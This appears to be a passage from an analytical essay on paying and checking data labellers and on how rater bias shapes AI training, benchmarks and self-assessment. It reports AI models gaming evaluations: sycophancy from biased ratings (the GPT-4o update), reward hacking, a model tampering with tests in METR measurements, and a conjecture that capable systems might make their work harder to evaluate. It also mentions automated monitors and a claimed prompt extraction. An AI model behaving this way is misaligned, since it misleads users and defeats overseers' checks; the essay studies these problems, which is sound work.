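| Visible instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The golden questions appear to separate careful workers from careless ones better, which would make sense if people follow an obvious instruction without reading the rest of the page. But the evidence is weak, because the two gaps differ by only 4 points, and with so few people and questions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 5 points or more. The experiment also had no group without checks or without a bonus, so it can show which workers were more accurate, but not whether golden questions make workers more careful.

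Golden questions measure care only on easy pairs. A labeller who reads quickly and guesses on hard pairs can still pass every golden question. Workers can also share the answers if a contractor reuses a small set, so Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions. If a reward model selects the questions, it may include some that it confidently gets wrong, and a labeller who answers these correctly may fail them unless a person has removed them.

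### A bonus for passing or pay for each point

Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts that a contractor could use to turn a labeller's score into pay. One pays a basic wage plus a bonus if the score reaches a pass mark. The other is linear, so each further point of agreement adds the same amount to pay. They assume that labellers can choose any level of care from 0 to 1, find each extra bit of care harder than the last, and dislike risk.

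The benchmark is an ideal case in which the company can see η and require the best level. In reality, even a careful labeller sometimes gets a low score by chance, and the company has to pay him extra to accept that risk. The shortfall is how much less the company gains under the contract than in the ideal case. When the number of pairs checked, *n*, is large, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with the bonus and to 1/*n* with linear pay.

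| Pairs checked | Bonus: 1/√(*n* log *n*) | Linear pay: 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

These are rates of improvement, so they can be compared only within each column. Checking ten times as many pairs cuts the shortfall to about a quarter with the bonus and to a tenth with linear pay. To halve the shortfall at 100 pairs, a contractor would need to check about 320 pairs with the bonus but only 200 with linear pay. No contract improves faster than the linear one, although another contract could have a shortfall that is smaller by a constant factor.

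Earlier work by Frick and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They assumed that workers choose among a few levels of effort, and found that a bonus does best and that its shortfall shrinks exponentially. To see why in the self-consistency example, suppose a labeller can be careful on either 50% or 80% of pairs, which gives expected scores of 72.5% and 86%, and the pass mark is 79%. With 100 repeated pairs, the more careful labeller fails about 2% of the time and the less careful one passes about 9% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, both errors almost disappear, so a careful worker runs almost no risk of missing the bonus.

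If the labeller can choose any level of care, then with 1,000 repeated pairs and the same pass mark, he can cut his care from 80% to 70% and still pass 98% of the time. To keep him at 80%, the contractor has to raise the pass mark towards 86%, where a careful labeller fails more often. More checks let the contractor set the mark closer to the level it wants without failing so many careful people, but the labeller always has a reason to reduce his care towards the mark. Linear pay gives him no such target, since every lapse reduces his pay by the same amount.

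The shortfall also depends on the type of check. At a care level of 80%, one repeated pair in the example gives as much information about η as 65 pairs judged by the expert. Using repeated pairs therefore divides the shortfall by about 65 with linear pay and by about 8 with the bonus.

Suppose care costs the labeller £10 × η² for a batch of work, or £6.40 at a care level of 80%. To keep him at that level, linear pay has to rise by 36p per percentage point if it is based on his agreement with himself, or by £2 per point if it is based on his agreement with the expert. With 100 pairs checked, luck would typically move his pay by about £1.20 under the first scheme and by about £10 under the second, which is more than the £6.40 his care costs him.

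If a labeller didn't mind risk, luck in his score would not matter, and pay that rose linearly with his score would achieve the ideal even if the contractor checked only one pair. But he would have to accept owing the contractor money after a bad enough score. A contractor that can't collect such debts has to offer weaker incentives or leave him with more of the gain.

Linear pay also makes it less clear what the contractor expects. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a pass mark sets a standard, whereas under linear pay the labeller has to work out how much care is worth taking. To do that, he needs to know how the contractor calculates the score, and most workers in the American survey didn't know how their own ratings were calculated.

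Both contracts depend on the contractor paying according to the score. A count of matching answers is more objective than an opinion, but the labeller can't check the count if only the contractor knows which pairs it repeated and how the answers compared.

### When rejecting good work saves money

A contractor that alone knows a labeller's score has a reason to understate it, like the editor who promised £10 for a good review and could avoid paying by calling it poor. The strength of this incentive depends on what happens to rejected work. Suppose a client pays the contractor £5 for each accepted item, and the contractor owes the labeller £3. If the contractor discards rejected items, rejecting a good one costs it the £2 profit, but if it can still sell them, each rejection saves it £3. A bonus based on the labeller's score creates the same incentive, because the client gets the labels whether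 or not the contractor pays the bonus.

The claim that contractors deliberately under-rate work is an inference. Workers report unexplained rejections and unpaid tasks, and one interviewee in the American survey described a colleague who lost access to almost $1,000 in his account until the platform reinstated him two years later. These reports are consistent with deliberate under-rating, but also with fraud controls that sometimes catch honest people. Records showing whether contractors sold the work they refused to pay for would help settle the question.

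The prospect of future dealings deters an employer from cheating a worker only if the employer expects to need that worker again, or to need others who will hear how the worker was treated. Katya's project ended within days. If a project has a 50% chance of closing each week, a contractor that cares only about that project cannot credibly promise a weekly bonus larger than its weekly gain from careful work. Mercor offered her another project a few days later, so a platform's relationship with a worker can outlast any one client. But the platform can recruit from a large pool, and new recruits may know little about how it treated earlier workers.

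Fixing the bonus total in advance would remove the temptation, as the editor's prize for the better of two reviews did. But labellers who review each other's work would then gain from marking each other down.

### Reviewers who are rated themselves

A reviewer on a platform usually doesn't pay the labeller, so she keeps no money by denying a bonus. Her verdicts depend more on how the contractor judges her. If the contractor compares them with a second reviewer's, she has the incentives of peer prediction and may report what she expects the other reviewer to say. If it pays her per task and rarely checks her work, she earns more by deciding quickly.

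A reviewer may also lose more by approving bad work than by rejecting good work, because a client is likely to notice some of the bad work she approves but may never see the good work she rejects. Suppose approving a bad item costs her £4 in lost earnings and rejecting a good one costs her £1. She then earns most by approving an item only if she is at least 80% sure it is good. If labellers can't appeal, rejecting good work costs her nothing, and she earns most by rejecting any item she doubts at all.

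Managers in ordinary firms tend to be lenient, and employers on one freelance site eventually gave nearly everyone five stars. Anonymous reviewers on a labelling platform may be too severe, because they don't know the labeller and have little to fear from him. The former Outlier worker's complaint about a reviewer outside her field fits this, but one complaint isn't enough to establish it, and people rarely complain about reviewers who approve too much. If reviewers are too severe, labellers may work less, as people did under the severe contract in the Rome experiment.

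### What labellers can do about a bad rating

In the earlier retaliation example, the editor could credibly promise a bonus of at most 80% of the damage the writer could do to her. By the same rule, a labeller whose departure would cost a contractor only £5 could rely on a promised bonus of at most £4.

Several accounts suggest that labellers have little power of this kind. A worker at Mercor told Business Insider that colleagues had wanted to boycott a project over its pay but couldn't afford to lose the income. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report by Germany's development agency GIZ, found that confidentiality agreements routinely prevent data workers in Asia and Africa from reporting harm or seeking redress. The agreements also make it harder for them to warn other workers, although many do so anonymously online.

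Public exposure can do more damage, but it may also hurt the workers. In February 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate recordings. In April, Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract. One worker, speaking to Arends, alleged that staff were told the newspaper report was the reason, and that a search for whoever leaked the information followed. She and several colleagues say the only reason Meta cited was compliance with Kenyan employment law.

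A labeller who feels cheated can stop reading the answers and guess. Guessing is hard to detect for the same reason that care is hard to reward. The risk of it deters a contractor from rating unfairly only if the contractor expects to lose money from bad labels, for example because the client tests them. If the client can't detect bad labels either, the harm falls on the client's AI system, and the contractor has no more reason to be fair. People in the Copenhagen experiment who punished low ratings could do so openly, so the experiment doesn't show whether underrated labellers guess more often. A contractor could study this with repeated pairs, by comparing labellers' consistency before and after a rejection.

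An appeal procedure would give labellers a safer way to make contractors pay for wrongful rejections. Suppose a contractor can reject a good item, save £3 and still sell the item. The labeller appeals 80% of the time, and an independent reader reverses 75% of the rejections appealed, so the contractor loses in 60% of cases. If it then owes only the original £3, cheating still saves it an average of £1.20 per item. To remove the incentive to cheat, the contractor must have to pay at least £5 when it loses (£3 divided by 60%). Honest rejections would still cost the contractor little as long as labellers seldom won appeals over poor work.

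Even without a penalty, appeals would correct some mistakes and give reviewers a reason not to reject good work. They would also cost money, because someone has to reread each disputed item. One worker said this extra work was why managers were reluctant to handle appeals. If the penalty were too high, the contractor would approve everything, as the editor did when she faced £150 of retaliation.

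Appeals to a second reader work better for checking proofs than for comparing answers, because a second mathematician can usually tell whether the first was right to reject a proof. When people split 70 to 30 over which of two answers is better, two careful readers disagree 42% of the time, so a second opinion would often overturn an honest first one. For such comparisons, a labeller could more usefully appeal against how his score was calculated, by asking to see the pairs he was shown more than once and the choice he made each time.

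## What rater bias does when ratings train an AI system

Repeated pairs and golden questions can show whether a labeller reads the answers, but even a careful labeller may favour answers that agree with him. An employee would have to notice this bias in his manager and decide whether to exploit it, but an AI system can learn to exploit it without doing either, because training makes whatever earned high ratings more common in its later answers.

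Selection alone has a similar effect. Suppose a developer has a system write 16 answers to a question and keeps the one that a rater scores highest. If the rater's scores match quality exactly, the answer she picks is on average 1.77 standard deviations better in quality than a typical one. If her scores are biased, the result depends on the kind of bias.

### Which biases a system learns

Constant leniency does no harm here either, because the rater still picks the same answer and a reward model uses only the difference between two scores. Leniency that varies between raters did much of the damage in firms, but here it also cancels out as long as the same rater judges both answers in a pair.

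Random error lowers the quality of the answer a rater picks. But the errors have no consistent direction, so they largely cancel out in an average of many raters, or in a reward model that learns from many thousands of choices.

A liking for something the system can produce, such as agreement, length or confidence, doesn't average out. Suppose the rating is

quality + β × agreement,

where agreement also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to quality. The table shows how far the chosen answer exceeds a typical one, in standard deviations.

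| Rater | Quality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, or lenient by a constant amount | 1.77 | 0 |
| Makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Average of ten raters with independent random errors | 1.68 | 0 |
| Likes agreement (β = 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of ten raters who all like agreement (β = 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In general, a rater's liking for agreement reduces the gain in quality to 1.77/√(1 + β²) and raises agreement by β times that amount. *R*², the measure of informativeness used earlier for employees' ratings, is 0.5 both for the single rater who makes random errors and for the one who likes agreement. An employer choosing whom to promote would therefore find their ratings equally useful, but a developer would not, because only the second rater's ratings make the system's answers more agreeable.

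The result also depends on how easily the system can vary the feature. If agreement has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the chosen answer is 0.79 points better than a typical one but 3.16 points more agreeable. A system can change its tone or length more easily than the soundness of its reasoning, so raters' mild preference for a certain tone can have a large effect.

### What happens as training continues

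Developers usually limit how far training can move a system from the base model it starts as, so that it keeps writing fluently. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the standard formula for the outcome in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(*t* × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The strength *t* is higher when the developer lets the system move further.

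In the example with β = 1, this formula raises average quality and average agreement by *t* each, if both follow a normal distribution. Suppose the harm from agreement equals 0.4 times its square, so that small departures from the usual level do little harm but extremes do more.

| Strength of training (*t*) | Rise in average rating | Rise in quality | Added harm from agreement | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
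| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.00 | 3.60 | −0.60 |

Beyond a strength of 1.25, ratings keep rising while the answers become less useful overall. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns high rewards without doing what the developer wanted. The developer could prevent it here by stopping at 1.25, but if nobody can verify the benefit, the developer can't tell from the ratings when to stop.

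Too little training can also leave users with worse answers. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses these values as rewards with *t* = 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the developer exaggerates the difference with rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

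Wang and colleagues proved that when rewards must lie between zero and some maximum, the best scheme gives the maximum to every answer above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up getting. Without the cap, the developer would exaggerate rewards without limit, which would push the system far from its base model and invite reward hacking. In their tests, the method won or tied against each alternative in over 66% of comparisons on average, as judged by the language model GPT-4.

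All this assumes that the developer knows what the user values. Suppose instead that the base model gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and that raters mistakenly score the flattering answer at 2 and the honest one at 1. By the same arithmetic, exaggerating the rewards raises the share of flattering answers from 23% to 69%. The method that corrects a biased base model therefore also amplifies the mistakes of biased raters.

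### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, cite a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues as early documentation of it. Wang and Huang suggest that it arises because raters struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from incorrect but pleasing ones, so the reward model gives too much weight to pleasing the user.

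The best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

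OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably favoured agreeable answers.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal is quality minus 0.25 × agreement, while users' feedback is quality plus agreement. If feedback gets 10% of the weight, the combined reward still discourages agreement slightly, with a coefficient of −0.125. At 20% the two effects cancel out, and at 30% the coefficient is +0.125, so the reward encourages agreement. Users' feedback could therefore look harmless in a trial at a low weight and still reverse the system's behaviour at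 a higher one.

It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data. The standing instructions may also have played a part. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them before and after the reversal, and had found changes that could have caused the flattery.

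OpenAI said it missed the problem because the update did well on its standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, and measured the result by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users liked it.

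The trial with users was unlikely to catch the model's sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them during training, they will do the same in the trial. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers were judging the model against the company's written principles. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that those principles include a section on avoiding sycophancy.

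In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced that it would change the model's training and instructions to steer it away from flattery. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage that Willison quoted on his blog. Users rate an answer as soon as they read it, long before they could find out whether the advice was good. In a longer account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and said it would be willing to hold back a model on qualitative evidence even when users like it.

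### Measuring the taste of a judge

Developers can't wait for users to rate every answer, so they also train systems on scores from judging models. Such a judge might favour the answer it reads first, longer answers, or answers it wrote itself. These biases affect training differently, even if they are equally strong.

Suppose a judge adds one point to whichever answer comes first. Under the reward model's formula, the judge then picks the first of two equally good answers 73% of the time. The system being trained can't learn to make its answers come first. If the developer shuffles the order, the bias becomes random error. Having the judge score each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the bias.

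A system trained on ratings can learn to write longer answers. Wang and Huang call the positive link between scores and length well documented. A developer can correct for the link, but a longer answer may be longer because it is more thorough. Suppose length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, and the judge adds one point for each standard deviation of length. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers then raises quality and length by 1.53 standard deviations each. If the developer removes every difference in scores that length can predict, length no longer rises, but quality still rises by only 1.53 because the correction also removes credit for thoroughness. The ideal correction removes only the judge's extra points for length, which raises quality by 1.77 and length by 0.88.

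A judge that adds a point to everything its own model wrote does no harm when it compares two answers from that model, because both get the point. The bias matters when the judge compares different models. Suppose a rival's answers are better by half a point, and unbiased raters would pick them 62% of the time. With the extra point, the judge picks its own model's answers 62% of the time. The bias can also affect training if the judge is really favoring familiar phrasing, because some of the system's answers will contain it and others won't.

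A developer can measure these tastes even though nobody can verify the quality of the answers. It can take an answer, add a sentence that praises the user's question, and ask the judge to choose between the two versions. If the judge picks the version with praise 60% of the time, praise adds about 0.4 points to the score it gives an answer. The same test works on human raters. However, the developer has to suspect a taste before testing for it, and has to change one feature without changing the content, which is easy for praise but hard for length.

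### When a rating covers only some qualities

A rater with no particular preferences can still distort a system by leaving something out of the ratings. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model, an employee with several tasks shifts effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy, as Sears's mechanics did.

Wang and Huang apply the model to AI systems. They start from five assumptions, which they consider undeniable.

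| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Several qualities | An answer has at least two separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity |
| Finite evaluation | The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does |
| Effective training | The system's effort responds to the evaluation |
| Finite resources | The system has a limited amount of effort to divide among the qualities |
| Interacting tools | Each tool the system can use adds a quality to evaluate, and so do some pairs of tools |

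"Effort" here means computation, and the theory requires only that the system behave as if it were pursuing a goal, whether or not it has interests of its own. A further assumption is that each quality's weight in that goal is (1 − γ) times its value to the developer plus, if the evaluation covers that quality, γ times the reward for it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's aims, which the system has partly absorbed.

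Wang and Huang prove that the system then puts less effort than is ideal into every quality that the evaluation leaves out. Suppose an answer has two equally valuable qualities, accuracy and clarity, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is to divide 100 units of effort equally. If the evaluation covers only clarity, with a reward equal to clarity's value, and γ is 0.5, the system spends 80 units on clarity and 20 on accuracy, and the total value is 5% below the ideal. If γ is 0.9, the system spends 99 units on clarity, and the total value is 23% below the ideal.

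This result depends mostly on the assumption about the system's goal, not on the five assumptions that Wang and Huang call undeniable. Once the evaluation adds weight to some qualities and none to others, the system must put less effort into the rest. It is reasonable to expect training to work this way, but the five assumptions don't imply that it does.

The number of dimensions in the evaluation also matters less than Wang and Huang suggest. In their model, the developer's goal is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. If a rater reported that sum accurately, the system would divide its effort ideally even though it received only one score. They object that a single score lets the system improve in only one direction, but in this case it would be the right direction. Scores do harm when they leave qualities out or weight them wrongly.

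Wang and Huang's other main tool is an index that divides the system's weight on a quality by the developer's weight on it. For many reward models, a developer can calculate how the score responds to each quality, and so estimate the index before releasing the system. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. Wang and Huang wrongly claim that a quality the evaluation covers gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. In the example with γ = 0.5, cutting the reward for clarity by 20% gives clarity an index of 0.9, but the system still spends 76 units on it instead of the ideal 50, because the index for accuracy is only 0.5.

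### More tools and more to check

Many AI systems now use tools such as search engines and code editors. Wang and Huang argue that the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because tools can be combined in pairs. If every pair matters, having 10 tools means checking 55 qualities, and having 100 means checking 5,050. A developer that checks five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100.

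This assumes that the share of pairs that interact stays constant as the number of tools grows. If each new tool works with only a few others, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage need not fall.

They conclude that the distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with better coverage. But their proof assumes that distortion always increases as coverage falls. They have not shown this, and in their own model distortion can decrease as coverage falls. The table extends the example with γ = 0.5 to more qualities of equal value, only one of which the evaluation covers.

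| Number of qualities | Share covered | Loss if the reward stays at 1 | Loss if the reward equals the number of qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If the reward for the one covered quality stays the same, that reward becomes a minor influence among a hundred, and the system mostly follows the aims it has absorbed. The loss grows only if the pressure from the evaluation grows too. This may well happen, because a developer that trains a system until its score stops rising gives that score a lot of influence. But this is an assumption about how developers train, and it doesn't follow from poor coverage alone.

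Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model more tools and testing whether it gets worse at things the evaluation doesn't cover. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, so that making the system more capable could leave the developer worse off. They acknowledge that their argument for this conjecture is only partial.

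### Rubrics

A developer can cover more qualities by replacing the overall impression with a rubric, a list of criteria like those the professionals at Mercor write. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share met, perhaps with more weight on the important criteria. An answer that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria gets a reward of 0.7.

Rubrics reduce the influence of a rater's general liking for an answer, because whether a financial analysis states its assumptions about interest rates has little to do with its tone. But rubrics also omit some aspects of quality. The next table returns to the choice of the best of 16 answers and assumes that the criteria capture some of the variation in quality perfectly and the rest not at all, and that using them cuts β from 1 to 0.2.

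| Basis of the score | Rise in quality | Rise in the feature the judge likes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Rubric that captures half of the variation in quality | 1.22 | 0.35 |
| Rubric that captures three-quarters of it | 1.50 | 0.35 |

A rubric that misses half of what makes an answer good therefore does about as well as the overall impression of a judge with a strong bias, and has a smaller side effect. Using the rubric to pick the best of 16 answers leaves the qualities it misses at their average level. Training on the rubric could reduce those qualities if the system has to put less effort into them to meet the criteria.

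The wording of a rubric can also encourage long answers, even if the judge doesn't like them. If a criterion requires only that an analysis mention exchange-rate risk, one vague sentence will satisfy it, and a long answer that mentions everything will satisfy most of the criteria. The rubric's author can add a criterion that deducts marks for irrelevant material, but then someone has to judge what is irrelevant.

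### How to weight a benchmark

Developers are also rated, through benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test items whose combined score lets outsiders compare AI systems, and a lab that wants a high score will work on whatever raises it. Most benchmarks give every item the same weight. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) treat the benchmark's designer as the principal and the lab as the agent, and ask how much each item should count.

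In their model, the lab chooses how much to invest in each way of improving its system. It dislikes risk, and the score is partly luck, because two training runs with the same plan can turn out differently. The designer wants to maximise the social value of the improvements, minus their cost and the burden of risk on the lab. With one item and one way to improve it, the best weight is

*xw*/(*x* + *rs*),

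where *w* is the social value of a point on the item, *x* is how cheaply the lab can improve it, *r* is the lab's dislike of risk and *s* is the variance due to luck. If *x* and *w* are 1 and *rs* is 0.25, the weight is 0.8. Baker and colleagues' formula also reduces the weight on a flawed measure, but there the problem was misdirected effort and here it is risk.

With many items, the formula for the weights becomes (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*, where *M* measures how far the work that improves one item also improves the others, Σ measures the noise in their scores, and *w* lists their social values. The weights can differ greatly from these values. Suppose one item is worth 1 per point but has a noisy score (*rs* = 1), and a second is worth nothing in itself but has a precise score (*rs* = 0.1). One unit of effort raises both by a point. In the second case below, the lab can also raise the worthless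 item on its own, at the same cost, by drilling the system on similar questions.

| What the lab can do | Weight on the valuable item | Weight on the worthless item |
|---|---|---|
| Only work that improves both | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Also drill for the worthless item | 0.34 | 0.31 |

When the same work improves both items, the designer should rely mostly on the worthless one, because its score is a more reliable sign of that work. Once the lab can improve the worthless item separately, the designer should cut its weight by more than half. The designer therefore needs to check what else might raise an item's score, as well as what the item measures.

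Haupt and colleagues then estimated rough versions of these quantities for OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice questions for language models. To measure social value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to automate or help with. They used a language model to match each question to types of work, and checked its judgements against people's. Weighted by importance, only 6% of the matches were to work that workers wanted AI both to automate and to help with, while 27–29% were to work in which they wanted little or no AI involvement.

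Mathematics did badly on this measure. The sample of 317 items included 52 on mathematics, and for each of these, at least one general-knowledge item was better for workers overall and no worse on either automation or help. This finding depends on counting only workers' wishes about their own tasks. Consumers, students and scientists might value mathematics more, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves them out.

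Training the model on example answers was the cheapest way to improve half of the items. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, was cheapest for 35%, and more of the initial training on large amounts of text was cheapest for 14%. Items in the last group typically cost 29 times as much to improve as those in the first. Weighting the items equally would therefore push labs toward the improvements that example answers can bring, whether or not those are the most valuable.

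The estimates are rough. They come from models with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far smaller than leading systems, and the rankings of individual items are often very uncertain. For example, one item about dogs performing tricks ranked 1,489th for ease of improvement, with a plausible range from 194th to 13,373rd. Haupt and colleagues did not calculate a full set of best weights, so their audit identifies items that probably count for too much but not how much they should count.

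### Developers who rate their own systems

A developer may also use its own model to judge how well that model is doing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on how much of the company's research its AI system, Claude, carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, these figures use a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

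Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings by examining internal messages and other records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

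Constant leniency would inflate the 26% figure, because the figure depends on how much work passes a fixed threshold. If the degree of automation across the company's work is normally distributed, the true figure is about 19% when the judging model is too generous by a quarter of a standard deviation, and about 35% when it is too harsh by the same amount.

The increase since February is better supported. A change in the judge could explain all of it only if the judge had become about 1.7 standard deviations more generous in six months. The same judge applied to both months would not produce such a shift unless the records had changed, which could happen if AI agents now describe their own work in messages that people used to write.

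The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But Mint reports that AI at least collaborates in over 90% of the work, so the actual speedup could be higher.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a more direct estimate of the speed. METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it after gaining extensive access to the company. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

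METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An independent rater has less reason than the developer to favour a particular answer, but readers still have to take the rating largely on trust. Surveying the company's staff is not an easy substitute. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

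Anthropic also uses AI to watch its AI agents. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents seldom do anything wrong or that the monitor seldom notices when they do. People would have to examine a random sample of the allowed actions to find out which.

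Even when an automatic test is used to check whether an AI system has succeeded, a rater may have to decide whether the success counts. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Understanding AI explains that METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took people about eight hours.

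METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, run from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating, such as tampering with the test instead of doing the task. Counting cheating as a success rather than a failure raises the estimate. Leaving out the tasks where the system cheated would also raise it if the system mostly cheats on tasks that it can't do honestly.

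The highest of these estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, Understanding AI gives a statistical uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for another model, Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of about 13. Testing on more tasks would narrow that range but wouldn't settle how to score a system that cheats. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who wants the work done. But neither score shows what the system could do if it stopped cheating, because tampering with a test leaves no evidence of whether the system could have passed it.

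## Whether AI agents respond to pay, ratings and fair treatment

Training on ratings can change an AI system's answers without the system wanting anything, whereas an employee promised a bonus weighs the money against the effort of earning it and decides how hard to work.

The principal-agent model assumes that an agent's aims are stable, so he still wants the money when the work is finished. It also assumes that he would rather avoid effort, since otherwise he would need no incentive, and that he has something to gain. Finally, it assumes that he can refuse the job, so the principal has to offer enough for him to accept.

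Whether an AI system fits depends on what counts as the agent. It could be the company that sells the system and bills for its use. It could be the trained model, which is a fixed set of numbers used to answer millions of requests. Or it could be the model within one conversation, where its behaviour also depends on what has been written there.

| Assumption | Company | Trained model | Model in one conversation |
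|---|---|---|---|
| Stable aims | Mostly profit | Uncertain, and more training can change them | Depend partly on the text it reads |
| Costly effort | Pays for the computation | Only if training penalised long reasoning | May stop early, though others pay for the computation |
| Something to gain | Revenue | Reward, but only during training | Usually just a promise in the text |
| Option to refuse | Can turn down a customer | None, since the developer decides when to run or retrain it | Can decline a request |

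The incentive model fits the company best, but some economists attribute the company's motives to the AI system. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) assume that AI agents maximise what users pay them minus the cost of the work, and they acknowledge that this partly conflates the agents with their providers. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in how well Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, handled complex tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the AI decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. Anthropic made both changes, so the case is evidence of how the company weighs cost against quality, not of whether the AI cares about money.

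### Paying the company for results

A customer who asks an AI service to summarise medical records sees the summary but not which model wrote it. The company can save money by using a cheaper model, and the customer would struggle to detect this from the answers alone. Common ways of charging don't help. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that charging by the token, the small unit of text that models process, encourages long answers, while a flat subscription encourages the company to spend less on each answer.

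They favour outcome-based contracts, which pay for results. In its 2026 guidance for businesses, for example, Amazon suggests paying an AI recruiting service one sum for each candidate it screens successfully and another for each hire. The quality of a summary is harder to verify than a hire, and a careful check costs money. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) propose starting with a cheap check and paying for a careful one only if the first gives certain results.

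Suppose a good model costs the company 10p more per answer than a poor one. A free automatic check passes 90% of the good model's answers and 50% of the poor one's. A human reader charges 5p per answer and approves 80% of the good model's answers and 40% of the poor one's, regardless of the automatic check's result. In each contract below, the bonus is just large enough to make the good model worth using.

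| When the company earns the bonus | Bonus | Average payment | Average cost of the reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer passes the free check | 25p | 22.5p | 0 | 22.5p |
| The reader approves the answer | 25p | 20p | 5p | 25p |
| The answer passes the free check, and then the reader approves it | 19.2p | 13.8p | 4.5p | 18.3p |

The last contract is cheapest because a poor model rarely passes both checks, so a smaller bonus is enough. If the reader charged more than about 9.6p, using the free check alone would be cheaper. Even under the last contract, the company receives 13.8p on average for using a model that costs it an extra 10p. Economists call the 3.8p difference an agency rent. The customer has to pay it because she can't see which model the company used and can't charge the company for bad answers.

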